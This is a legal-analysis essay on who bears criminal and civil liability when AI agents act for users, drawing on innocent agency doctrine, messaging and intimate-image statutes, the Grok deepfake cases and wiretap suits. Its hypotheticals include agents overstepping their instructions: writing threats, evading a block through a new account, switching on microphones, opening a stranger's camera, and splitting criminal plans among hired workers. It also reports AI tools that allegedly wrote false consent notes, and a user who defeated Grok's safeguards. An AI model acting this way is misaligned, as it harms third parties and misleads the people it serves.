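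Innocent agency is also difficult to apply to offences that only certain people can commit, such as abuse of office by a public official. Suppose an outsider forces an official to misuse public powers. The Attorney-General's Department explains that under the Australian code, the outsider is not guilty of this offence through innocent agency, because he is not an official. The *Model Penal Code* would allow a conviction, unless that would defeat the purpose of restricting the offence to officials. Under that approach, a human intermediary can supply the status that the defendant lacks, but an AI agent cannot because it never holds an office.

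### An agent that departs from the plan

The two views differ more sharply if the agent does something the user did not ask for. On the instrument view, the software's choice does not break the causal chain between the user's act and the result. Kızılırmak argues that an AI system's behaviour is not equivalent to a third party's intervention, because the system cannot act in the criminal law sense. He therefore places responsibility on the people behind the machine, although he accepts that causation becomes harder to establish as systems become less predictable. If causation is established, the user's guilt depends on their state of mind.

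The innocent agency rule can protect the user at an earlier stage. The Australian version requires the prosecution to prove that the defendant intentionally brought about the conduct. The householder who asked an agent to keep track of events at home did not intentionally bring about a sound recording. Both views would lead to an acquittal if the recording offence required intention, but if it were a strict liability offence, the instrument view could lead to a conviction, while the Australian rule would not.

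That protection is not universal. The *Model Penal Code* requires only that the defendant caused the conduct with whatever culpability the offence demands, which is none for a strict liability offence. New Zealand's Crimes Bill of 1989, by contrast, covered only a defendant who intended the agent to commit the act. Alldridge criticised this restriction because the older cases had not imposed it.

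A departure from the plan does not always help the defendant. In *Michael*, the poison reached the baby by a route the mother had not foreseen, but she intended the result. A user who wants someone to receive a threat is in a similar position if the agent sends it by text message instead of email. The user has a better argument if the agent was supposed to send a polite request and wrote a threat instead.

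Hallevy's second model deals with agents that go beyond the crime their programmer planned. As Kızılırmak describes it, the programmer is also liable, on the basis of negligence, for a further crime that was a foreseeable consequence. The model does not apply if nobody planned a crime, so it would not cover the householder.

Krook would make a user liable for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as a possibility. He relies on *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), a decision about people who commit crimes together. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), and English courts now treat foresight as evidence of intention rather than a substitute for it.

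### An agent that recognised the offence

Suppose the man's agent writes in its log that his former partner has blocked him and that further messages may amount to harassment. It then opens a new account and keeps sending messages. A human assistant who wrote the same note and carried on would no longer be an innocent agent but a principal offender, and the man would at most be an accessory.

If a court applied this reasoning to software, the man could escape liability altogether. An agent that recognised the offence would not count as an innocent agent, but it could not be guilty of the offence either, so there would be no principal offender for him to have helped. A user's defence would therefore become stronger as agents got better at recognising offences.

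Courts can avoid this by treating "innocent" as meaning "not criminally responsible", as English law does with children. A nine-year-old pickpocket may know that stealing is wrong, but he is too young to commit a crime, and on the orthodox view the adult who sent him is the thief. The *Model Penal Code* refers to an "innocent or irresponsible" person, and the Australian code requires no proof of innocence. *Pinkstone* does not rule out this reading, because the two judges relied on the officers' independence, whereas the man's agent was still pursuing the task he had given it.

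If the AI agent is treated as an instrument, the problem does not arise. The log does not change whose act it was, but if the user read the log, it may be evidence of what the user knew.

### Does the doctrine misdescribe what happened?

Alldridge would abolish the doctrine, even for human intermediaries. His main example is Fagin, who sends boys out to steal handkerchiefs in Charles Dickens's *Oliver Twist*. "Fagin did not steal," Alldridge writes. He procured thefts and then handled stolen goods. In Alldridge's view, charging him with stealing the handkerchiefs stretches the meaning of "steal" and violates the principle of legality, under which courts may punish only conduct that the law clearly prohibits.

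Alldridge also thinks the doctrine makes it unclear when the defendant must have the guilty mind. Fagin might be asleep when a boy takes a handkerchief, just as a user might be asleep when an agent sends a message. A court could look at what Fagin had in mind when he sent the boy out, but Alldridge points out that courts assess accessories this way and asks why they should then call Fagin a principal offender.

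The American scholar Sanford Kadish saw no moral reason to distinguish between a person who helps a guilty offender and one who causes an unwitting person to do the same thing. The Law Commission replied that any oddity was in the name "principal", not in the substance. It also thought ordinary people would struggle to understand why someone who used an unsuspecting nurse to kill was only an accessory to murder. Alldridge answered that murder is a result offence, so the killer is a principal offender anyway.

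The best reply to Alldridge is that the codes have solved much of the problem. He concedes that a provision about *causing* conduct does not require anyone to pretend that the defendant performed it, and that the *Model Penal Code* resolves the issue of timing by requiring the defendant to have the guilty mind when sending out the intermediary. His objection is much stronger when a court stretches a verb without such a provision, and the instrument view may lead courts to do that. Saying that a user "entered" a garage by sending in a robot stretches the verb as much as saying that Fagin stole.

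Alldridge's own solution would not work for AI agents. He would convict Fagin as an accessory to the boys' wrongful acts, because their youth excuses only them. This requires somebody to have broken the law's prohibition, even if that person has an excuse. When software performs the conduct, no person has committed a wrongful act to which the user could be an accessory. Alldridge also suggests, more usefully, that if a legislature wants people to be able to commit an offence through an agent, it should say so in the definition of that offence.

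### When the agent hires a human

An AI agent can also give instructions to people. With access to a payment card and an account on a freelance platform, it can hire them for physical work. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post jobs for people. In a February 2026 posting, an agent asked for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Krook notes that the site is opaque and that some users call it a scam, but he thinks it shows that AI agents could hire people this way.

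An AI agent could use the same method in a crime. It might split a plan into lawful errands, such as renting a storage unit or buying tickets to a sporting event, and give each one to a different worker, so no worker sees the whole plan. Krook concludes that workers who know nothing of the crime are innocent agents. Those who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid asking may not be.

The doctrine fits well when an AI agent recruits an unknowing person to perform the act. Suppose the man's AI agent hires a courier to take a letter to his former partner, and the man intends the contact to be criminal harassment. The courier is a person who knows nothing of that intent, so the man has caused an innocent person to deliver the letter. It should not matter that software chose the courier. The mother in *Michael* did not choose the boy who gave her baby the poison, and he was still her innocent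 agent. Even Kızılırmak, who rejects the doctrine for software, accepts that a manufacturer could commit an offence through a human who unknowingly operates its AI system.

Innocent agency can pass responsibility from an innocent courier to the guilty person who sent the courier, but if the man did not intend or foresee anything unlawful, there is no guilty person. Krook gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to establish the company and organise meetings. The user never meant to commit a crime, and the workers may not have known about one, so there may be no guilty person in this case either.

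Krook examines the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds clear liability in only one and no liability in nine. These figures make the gap in liability look larger than it is, because each outcome concerns only one party, and several parties can escape liability in a scenario where another is guilty. Five of the 20 outcomes also concern the AI agent, which cannot be liable under current law.

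To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for both users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. This would remove the protection that innocent agency traditionally gives deceived messengers. It would also put pressure on workers when the user is anonymous. Krook warns that the worker may then be the only human the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible.

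## Who sends the message or publishes the image?

Courts need the doctrine of innocent agency only when a statute's verb seems to describe someone other than the defendant. Many verbs are broad enough to cover a person who arranges for the act to be done, and at least one recent offence can be committed just by making a request. Courts can therefore identify the actor from the statute's wording without deciding what an AI agent is.

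Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to win back customers who have stopped buying. The agent finds four hundred email addresses, some in the shop's old orders and some on the web, and sends each one an advertisement under a made-up sender name. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 makes it unlawful for any person to "initiate" a commercial email with materially false information about its source. The Act, codified as *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022), defines initiating as originating or transmitting a message, or procuring its origination or transmission, and expressly allows for more than one initiator.

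The shop owner seems to have procured the emails in the ordinary sense of the word, but not as the Act defines it. Congress wrote the definition to catch people who hire spammers, and it covers only someone who pays or induces "another person" to initiate a message. The agent is not a person, so the case against the owner rests on the word "originate", which the Act does not define. Someone who orders an advertising campaign can naturally be said to originate it, so the gap in the definition of "procure" is probably harmless.

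The company that runs the agent may lack an exemption that covers ordinary email providers. The Act exempts "routine conveyance", meaning the automatic relaying of a message, but only if another person has identified the recipients or provided their addresses. An email provider qualifies because its customer enters the address. Here the agent found some of the addresses itself. If the company's servers sent the emails to those addresses, the exemption may not apply, and transmitting them would make the company an initiator alongside the shop owner.

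### Causing a message to be sent

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines sending in a way that suits AI agents better. Section 181 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to send a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm. The sender must intend that someone who encounters the message will fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about that. Under section 182, a person also sends a message by *causing* it to be sent, transmitted or published electronically, and the definition does not require that another person do the sending. It also does not matter who created the content. The Act's examples are forwarding a direct message and sharing a post, but the rule also covers words that a model wrote.

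The man whose agent wrote to his former partner could therefore be the sender of every message, although he saw none of them. He might reply that he caused the agent to send polite requests, but not a threat he never asked for. The Act does not specify how close the connection between a person's conduct and the message must be.

The prosecution must prove the sender's state of mind "at the time of sending". That wording doesn't clearly allow a court to look back to the moment of the instruction, as the *Model Penal Code* does. The same difficulty arises with human intermediaries.

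The same part of the Act has a narrower offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm. Its list of relevant acts includes sending, transmitting and publishing a communication, but not causing one to be sent. Section 184 separately treats someone who arranges for "a person (D2)" to do the act as having done it too. An AI agent cannot be D2, so a user who had an agent send such messages would be guilty only if a court held that the user had personally sent them. The difference is probably an accident of drafting, since Parliament had no obvious reason to want a wider verb for threats than for encouraging self-harm.

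For both offences, the provider of an internet service "by means of which" someone sends a communication does not count as the sender. This exemption does not depend on who chose the recipients or wrote the words. The wording would therefore allow a company that offers an AI agent online to claim the exemption even if its model composed the threat. But it would also allow a prosecutor to answer that the message was sent by means of the email service, and that the agent used that service.

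### Who makes a robocall?

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, the main US law on automated calls, forbids any person to "make" certain calls to mobile phones, or "initiate" certain calls to home lines, without consent. It defines neither verb. In a 2015 order, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out a test for who makes or initiates a call, which also applies to text messages. A person does so if they take the steps necessary to physically place the call, or if they are so involved in it that the law should treat them as having initiated it.

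The FCC applied the test to three apps. YouMail sent an automatic text to people who had phoned its user, and the FCC held that YouMail did not initiate those texts, because the user had decided whether to send them and to whom. TextMe wrote invitations to join its service, but the user had to choose to invite friends, select them and press send, so the user was the caller. Glide was the caller because it texted everyone in a user's contact list with almost no involvement from the user.

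This is probably the most useful test in American law for messages that an agent sends, because it breaks the act into decisions about whether to send, when, to whom and in what words. The man chose the recipient and decided to contact her, while his agent chose the words and the timing, so he looks more like a TextMe user than a Glide user. The shop owner's agent also chose many of the recipients, which brings the company that runs the agent closer to Glide. The FCC also considers whether a calling platform knowingly let customers use it unlawfully. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, however, federal trial courts have not had to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act.

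The best-known case of a machine delivering a message did not involve an autonomous system. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's, urging them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician to make the recording with voice-cloning software. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The next month, the FCC confirmed that a cloned voice is an "artificial" voice under the robocall law.

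In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a provision that forbids a person to "cause" a caller ID service to transmit misleading information with intent to defraud or cause harm. The word "cause" covered Kramer because he had ordered the calls, even though other companies dialled and carried them. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for failing to check the caller ID information properly. That failure breached Lingo's own duty, so the FCC did not need to treat it as the caller.

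New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. He admitted arranging the calls. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not approved it, and that he had not impersonated a candidate, since Biden wasn't on the ballot and the message never named him. The acquittal therefore gives little guidance on who the actor is when a machine is involved, especially as Kramer had settled the script in advance and used software only for the voice.

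### A chatbot in someone else's name

James Florence left more to the software. According to federal prosecutors in Massachusetts, he harassed a university professor for years and set up chatbots to impersonate her on the websites CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI. He gave the chatbots her personal details, including her home address, and they held sexual conversations with strangers and invited them to her house. Florence wrote the instructions, but he did not write the replies and could not have known who would start a conversation.

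In January 2025, prosecutors announced that Florence had agreed to plead guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking. The federal statute applies to anyone who, with intent to harass or intimidate, "uses" an interactive computer service or another electronic facility to engage in a course of conduct that causes, or would be expected to cause, substantial emotional distress. A chatbot website can easily be the thing used. Prosecutors had to show that running the chatbots was part of Florence's conduct, but not that he sent each invitation.

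Florence had also stolen from the professor's home and posted doctored pictures of her, so the charges did not depend on the chatbots, and because he agreed to plead guilty, no court had to test the theory. The statute's verb would probably have covered his use of the chatbots anyway. The intent requirement limits the statute's reach. Florence plainly met it, but a user with a vaguer goal might not.

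### Publishing an intimate image

Congress used a similar construction in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a crime for any person "to use an interactive computer service to knowingly publish" certain intimate images of an identifiable individual. Neither the Act nor the statute it amends defines "knowingly" or "publish", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

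For a real picture of an adult, the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew or should have known that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the picture was taken or obtained. It must also prove that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that publication caused harm or was intended to. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor, though the offence involving minors requires a specific intent, such as to humiliate the child.

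The Act has a parallel offence of publishing a "digital forgery" without consent. A digital forgery is an intimate image made or altered with AI or other technology that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. Making a forgery and keeping it private is not an offence under this Act, so prompting an AI to make one does not by itself violate it.

Before the Act passed, the American Action Forum, a policy institute, warned that "knowingly publish" could make platforms criminally liable for what their users post. Section 230, which usually protects online services from liability for other people's content, does not apply to federal crimes. Congress did extend to the new offences an existing defence for people who only provide access or connection to a network they do not control, but that defence excludes the creation of content. An internet provider can rely on it, but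 a company that runs both the platform and the model that made the picture would have much more trouble. Its best protection is probably the requirement that it acted "knowingly" when it published the picture.

The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, regardless of who published it.

### Does a prompt create an image or request one?

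England and Wales have separate offences for sharing, creating and requesting intimate images. Sharing has been an offence in its present form since January 2024. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the creating and requesting offences, which apply to fake intimate images of adults. A person commits the creating offence by intentionally creating such an image without the consent of the person shown, and without reasonably believing that they consent. The requesting offence covers intentionally requesting the creation of such an image, "either in general or specific terms". *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought both into force on 6 February 2026.

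The requesting offence removes the problem of attribution because the defendant's own request is the forbidden act. The offence is complete even if nobody makes the image. This is close to Alldridge's recommendation that legislatures write acting through others into the definition of each offence.

The drafters had human recipients in mind. A request must be directed to "a particular person or persons", or be available to one or more persons or to people generally. A prompt typed privately into an image generator may never reach a human reader. A prosecutor could argue that the prompt is directed to the company running the generator, which is a legal person, but that is a strained description of typing into a machine.

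"Creating" fits the private prompt better. A photographer creates a photograph even though the camera forms the image, and a person who describes a picture to a generator and receives it has used a tool in much the same way. The definition of a request explains why Parliament also needed a separate requesting offence. That offence deals with people who commission images from other people, including people abroad, while the creating offence deals with people who make images themselves. The separate offence therefore does not imply that asking a generator for an image falls short of creating it.

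On this reading, a user whose private prompt produces the image commits the creating offence. If the generator refuses, the user may have committed neither the creating nor the requesting offence, because English law generally does not punish attempts at offences that only magistrates can try, and the creating offence is one of them. But anyone who posts a request on social media has made it available to people generally, so the requesting offence applies even if the request was meant for a machine.

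### The former partner and the album, element by element

We can now compare the man's messages and the woman's album with the statutes. We will assume that the ninth of his agent's eleven messages threatens to break his former partner's legs if she does not meet him.

| Element | The ninth message: UK threat offence | The nude picture: UK sharing offence | The nude picture: TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
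| Act | He sends the message or causes someone or something to send it. Probably met by his instruction. | She gives, shows or makes the picture available "by any means". Probably met, since she ordered a public album. | She uses an online service to publish the picture. Probably met. |
| Content | A threat of death or serious harm. Met if the injury threatened is serious enough. The other ten messages would not count if they only ask to meet. | A person in an intimate state. Met. | An intimate image of an identifiable adult. Met if viewers can tell who he is. |
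| Circumstances | None. | He does not consent. Met. | He had a reasonable expectation of privacy and never exposed himself publicly, and the picture is of no public concern. Probably met. |
| Result | None. | None. | Harm to him, unless she intended harm. Depends on the evidence. |
| State of mind | At the time of sending, he intends her to fear the threat or is reckless about that. Doubtful. | She shares the picture intentionally and does not reasonably believe that he consents. Doubtful if she did not know it was in the album. | She publishes the picture knowingly. Doubtful for the same reason. |
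| The company behind the agent | Not the sender if the agent is an internet service "by means of which" the message went out. Arguable. | The same exemption and the same argument. | The access defence may not fit, but nobody at the company knew about the picture. |

The woman cannot rely on her former boyfriend having sent her the picture. The American statute provides that disclosing an image to one person does not establish consent to its publication. Under the English offence, consent may be general or specific, but it must cover the particular act of sharing. The agent could not have learned from the picture itself that the former boyfriend objected.

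### Grok: user, company or account?

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has its own account on X, the social network in the same corporate group, and replies publicly when people tag it. Fortune (2026) reported that in late December 2025 users discovered they could ask it to edit pictures from other people's profiles. Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case* gives the example "hey @grok put her in a bikini." The account posted the edited images in reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January. xAI then restricted the feature to paying users.

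The user had publicly asked for a particular kind of picture of a particular woman. xAI's model made the picture, and the Grok account posted it under its own name. Under the FCC's approach to text messages, the user looks like the actor because the user decided whether to act, when, and against whom. The volitional conduct test from copyright law supports the same conclusion. Neither approach rules out the company as an actor too.

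The English provider exemption protects X as the platform on which people share images. It is less clear whether the exemption protects xAI as the operator of the account, since an ordinary account holder who posts an intimate image has no such exemption. The account is not a person, so it cannot commit the offence.

Not every picture was criminal. In England and Wales, sharing fake intimate images of adults was already an offence, but creating or requesting them became one four weeks after the period the campaign group measured. The definition of an intimate state also excludes images that show only what people ordinarily see in public, so an image of someone in an ordinary bikini may not qualify, whereas one of someone in a transparent bikini could. Separate, older laws cover sexual images of children.

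#### The company's answer

X blamed the users. Its safety team warned that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploads such content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

xAI has since taken the same position in court. In July it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man already facing criminal charges, for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as apparently the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. A second suit followed in August, against an Arkansas photographer accused of using client photographs of minors, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer,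 Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026).

The comparison with uploading is weak because a person who uploads a picture brings it from somewhere else, whereas xAI's system made these pictures and its account posted them. The company has a better argument against Harwood, who it says wrote prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. If that is true, he did much more to determine the result than someone who typed one sentence under a stranger's photograph in January.

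#### The claimants' answer

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January. Her complaint, quoted in The Verge (2026), maintains that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation." It attributes both the generating and the publishing to xAI because Section 230 protects a service only against liability for information that someone else provided. If xAI created the pictures, even in part, the protection should not apply. She also argues that Grok is unreasonably dangerous as designed, which would make xAI's design work the wrongful conduct.

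xAI quickly countersued. In July a federal judge in New York refused to pause the transfer to Texas of what appears to be her case, while she asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

A proposed class action, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), began in California on 23 January. Four people are now suing, and xAI asked the court to halt the case and move it to Texas (KQED, *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*). The judge refused both requests in late September (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Three Tennessee teenagers brought another suit in California in March. Miller (2026) sees it as a possible test of Section 230 (*US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

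Public authorities have relied on consumer protection law instead. Baltimore sued in March (The Jerusalem Post). On 23 November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies (Outlook India's *Weak Safeguards Were A Feature* (2026)). According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), the states argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. On that theory, the states can win without proving that a company published any particular picture.

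In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato filed a High Court claim against xAI on 3 June for breach of data protection law and misuse of private information. The Next Web's *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* presents the case as a dispute about whether the user or the company made the image. The court may not have to choose, because more than one party can be responsible for processing the same personal data. In July she also asked for an order barring Grok from generating sexualized images of her (JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026)).

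#### The regulators' answer

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It is examining whether X did enough to protect people from illegal content, a duty X can breach even if its users are the ones who commit the offences. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The duty depends on an assumption about who shared the pictures. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that its illegal-content rules apply to AI-generated material only if users share it with each other or encounter it through search. Ofcom can therefore hold X responsible under these rules for pictures that the Grok account posted at a user's request only if they count as user content, much as X suggests. Ofcom also said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app, where users may not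 share images with each other.

Section 226 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out who provides certain services, and for that purpose it treats whoever makes an automated tool available as having control over the content it generates. Parliament could have written a similar rule for the criminal offences but gave service providers an exemption instead.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when the regulator updated its case page on 14 October. Ofcom had stopped examining the child-protection duties for the time being, without making findings, after X fixed a problem with age checks. It had not announced a provisional decision on illegal content, but it promised another update before the end of the year. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office,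 opened one on 3 February. The Information Commissioner's Office is investigating both how xAI developed Grok and how X and xAI used it.

#### New verbs for the company

Some legislatures have written laws that apply to the company without relying on verbs such as "publish". A Minnesota law permits fines against technology companies that *enable* users to create nude images of real people. xAI is challenging the law, but a federal judge has let the state enforce it while the case proceeds, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

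Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 includes an offence of *supplying* AI tools for creating fake nude images. The law firm Kingsley Napley says it targets providers and distributors of software designed to strip clothes from pictures. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that its product wasn't designed for that. Under a law like this, evidence about how the company built the product would matter more than who typed the prompt. Virginia and Oregon already allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

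## Who records, tracks or intercepts when an agent sets up a device?

The householder's agent changed one setting on a camera, and for the rest of the week the camera recorded whenever somebody spoke. When an agent sets up a device, the forbidden event may happen days later, while neither the user nor the agent is doing anything, whereas it happens almost immediately when an agent sends a message. The delay also gives the user a chance to discover the setting and change it.

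### What the device offences cover

The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) contains the main offences in the federal Wiretap Act. One applies to any person who "intentionally intercepts, endeavors to intercept, or procures any other person to intercept" a phone call, an electronic message or a spoken conversation. Another covers intentionally using a device to intercept a spoken conversation, including a device that transmits by radio, such as a wireless camera. The maximum sentence is five years.

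Intercepting a communication means acquiring its contents with a device. American courts have treated the recording itself as the acquisition, even if nobody plays it back. Someone who plants a microphone to catch a conversation that never takes place has still endeavoured to intercept one. Silent video doesn't acquire the contents of a conversation, so a camera with its microphone off is outside the Act.

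As with the shop owner's emails, "procures" does not cover instructing an AI agent, so the case against a user must be based on the user's own interception or use of the device.

Private individuals may record a conversation if they take part in it or if a participant agreed beforehand. They lose this protection if they record "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tortious act is a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy. Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026) explains that in *Nichols v. PeaceHealth* (March 2026), a federal judge in Washington State required that the person intend to commit a wrong separate from the recording. Someone who tapes a colleague to blackmail her has such an intent.

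California requires everyone's consent, and *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (N.D. Cal. 2025) quotes both of the state's main provisions. Section 632 of the Penal Code punishes a person who intentionally uses a device to record a confidential communication, including a face-to-face one, without the consent of all parties. A conversation is confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Section 631 applies to calls and messages in transit. It prohibits tapping a line, learning the contents without everyone's consent, using what was learned, and aiding or employing another person to do any of these things.

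Section 637.7 of the same code makes it a misdemeanour to use an electronic tracking device, attached to a vehicle or another movable thing, to determine a person's location or movement. The offence does not apply if the vehicle's registered owner, lessor or lessee has consented. Suppose a user lends his sister a suitcase and asks his agent to make sure it comes back. The agent switches on a tag in the lining and reports the suitcase's location every hour. The section has no word such as "intentionally", but "to determine" implies a purpose, and the user wanted to follow the suitcase rather than his sister.

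Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 suits AI agents unusually well. A person commits the offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that at the time. Typing an instruction to an agent causes a computer to perform a function, so a court would not have to decide who "entered" the target, the issue the Ninth Circuit considered in Amazon's case. The mental element is harder to apply. If a user asks an agent to check the cameras at home, and the agent finds an old password and opens a former flatmate's camera too, the user caused the function but did not intend that access.

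### Tape recorder or eavesdropper?

Companies that supply recording software usually say it is the tool of whoever switched it on. Two older California cases, both discussed in *Taylor*, frame the dispute. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and later played the tape to others. He had not violated section 631, because the other person always knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone secretly listen to her call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court allowed the claim against the listener, and objected to any "unannounced second auditor, whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device".

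Courts could treat an AI system on a call as the tape recorder or as the second auditor. When Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's restaurant in California, ConverseNow's software thanked her for calling Domino's and took her name, address and card details. ConverseNow argued that it was merely an extension of the restaurant. Some judges accept that argument if the supplier only captures data for its client. Others ask whether the supplier has the *capability* to use the conversation for its own purposes.

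Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test and refused to dismiss Taylor's case. Section 631 already has a separate clause against using intercepted information, so the clause against listening would add very little if a supplier counted as a third party only when it used the information. The *Ribas* court also did not consider what the secret listener planned to do with what was said.

The judge in *Ambriz v. Google* had applied the same test six months earlier. Callers to several large companies sued over Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which processes customer service calls. The judge first dismissed the case under an exemption for telephone companies, then let an amended complaint proceed in February 2025. Google's terms gave it a conditional right to use call data. The judge thought it "would be illogical" for Google to reserve a right to do something it could not do (quoted in Top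 Class Actions, 2025).

The case has not reached trial. In June 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss a third amended complaint, arguing that its customers had told callers that outside providers would use the recordings, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). The plaintiffs answered that Google needed to obtain consent itself and could not rely on its customers' policies, according to the summary of their brief in MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). Google filed its reply on 10 September (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case*, 2026).

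#### The note-taker in the meeting

Otter.ai makes a note-taker that joins, transcribes and summarizes online meetings. Justin Brewer never had an Otter account, but another participant's note-taker recorded him. He sued Otter in August 2025, and the court combined his case with three others. Otter argued that it acts at the account holder's direction and so cannot be an eavesdropper.

On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the federal and California wiretapping claims against Otter proceed but dismissed the computer-hacking claims, with permission to amend them. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own purposes, including machine learning, and may now try to prove it. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling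 by describing it as a holding that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper.

The federal claim faces an extra obstacle because the account holder's consent would normally make the recording lawful, so the plaintiffs rely on the exception for recordings made for a tortious purpose. O'Connell writes in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that Lee found this theory plausible. The theory is hard to reconcile with *Nichols* if the only wrong is the recording itself, but training a commercial model on a stranger's speech is arguably a separate wrong.

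Another federal judge reached the opposite result in January 2026 in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, where RingCentral's phone service transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. Farley and Saladrigas (2026) explain in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* that the Wiretap Act exempts a communications provider that intercepts in the ordinary course of its business, and that the judge considered the AI analysis essential to what RingCentral sold. Improving the AI with call data was "at minimum incidental" to the service, according to Inside Class Actions. RingCentral was therefore not liable under federal law for the same kind of secondary use that made ConverseNow a third party in California.

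#### Does capability make someone the actor?

The capability test protects callers, who cannot see what a supplier does with their words, but it is an odd way to decide who acted. Almost any company that stores recordings on its own servers is technically able to study them, so the answer tends to depend on what its terms of service allow. A supplier could become an eavesdropper by changing a contract clause, even if its software works exactly as before.

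Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* contrasts *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which the Ninth Circuit threw out a website-tracking claim because the plaintiff had suffered no actual harm. This requirement limits who can sue in federal court, but a prosecutor does not need an injured plaintiff. Evidence may be a greater obstacle than the harm requirement. *Taylor*, *Ambriz* and the Otter ruling tested only the plaintiffs' allegations, but in June 2026 a judge granted summary judgment to Papa John's and its call-centre company in *Guerra v. Papa John's*. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) presents that decision as a shift in favour of call centres.

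An account holder may be liable even if the software is only a tool. Under section 632, even a participant needs everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. If Otter is only a tool, the account holder who invited it is the one who recorded the others. Otter's terms address this with an instruction to account holders to "make sure you have the necessary permissions". If Otter is a third party, the account holder may still be liable under section 631 for aiding or employing it.

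### The microphone in the living room

Suppose the householder had asked only for "security", and the agent turned on the microphone as well as the camera.

The cleaner and the two friends are the only parties to what they say in that room. The householder's ownership of the house and the camera does not replace their consent. Under federal law, the cleaner's advance agreement would be enough for conversations that include the cleaner. In California, the friends would also have to agree. The agent's records may not prove who agreed. For example, in two California lawsuits that Farley and Saladrigas describe, patients allege that AI tools recorded their medical appointments and then wrote notes falsely stating that they had consented.

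A person who starts a recording can also stop being a party to the conversation while the device is running, as when the householder starts recording a chat with the friends and then goes out. Similarly, a scientist at a New Jersey engineering firm left the online meeting in which her employer had dismissed her. According to Clifford Chance, the AI note-taker Fireflies.ai kept transcribing her colleagues after she left and then sent her the transcript, which she is now using in a discrimination suit.

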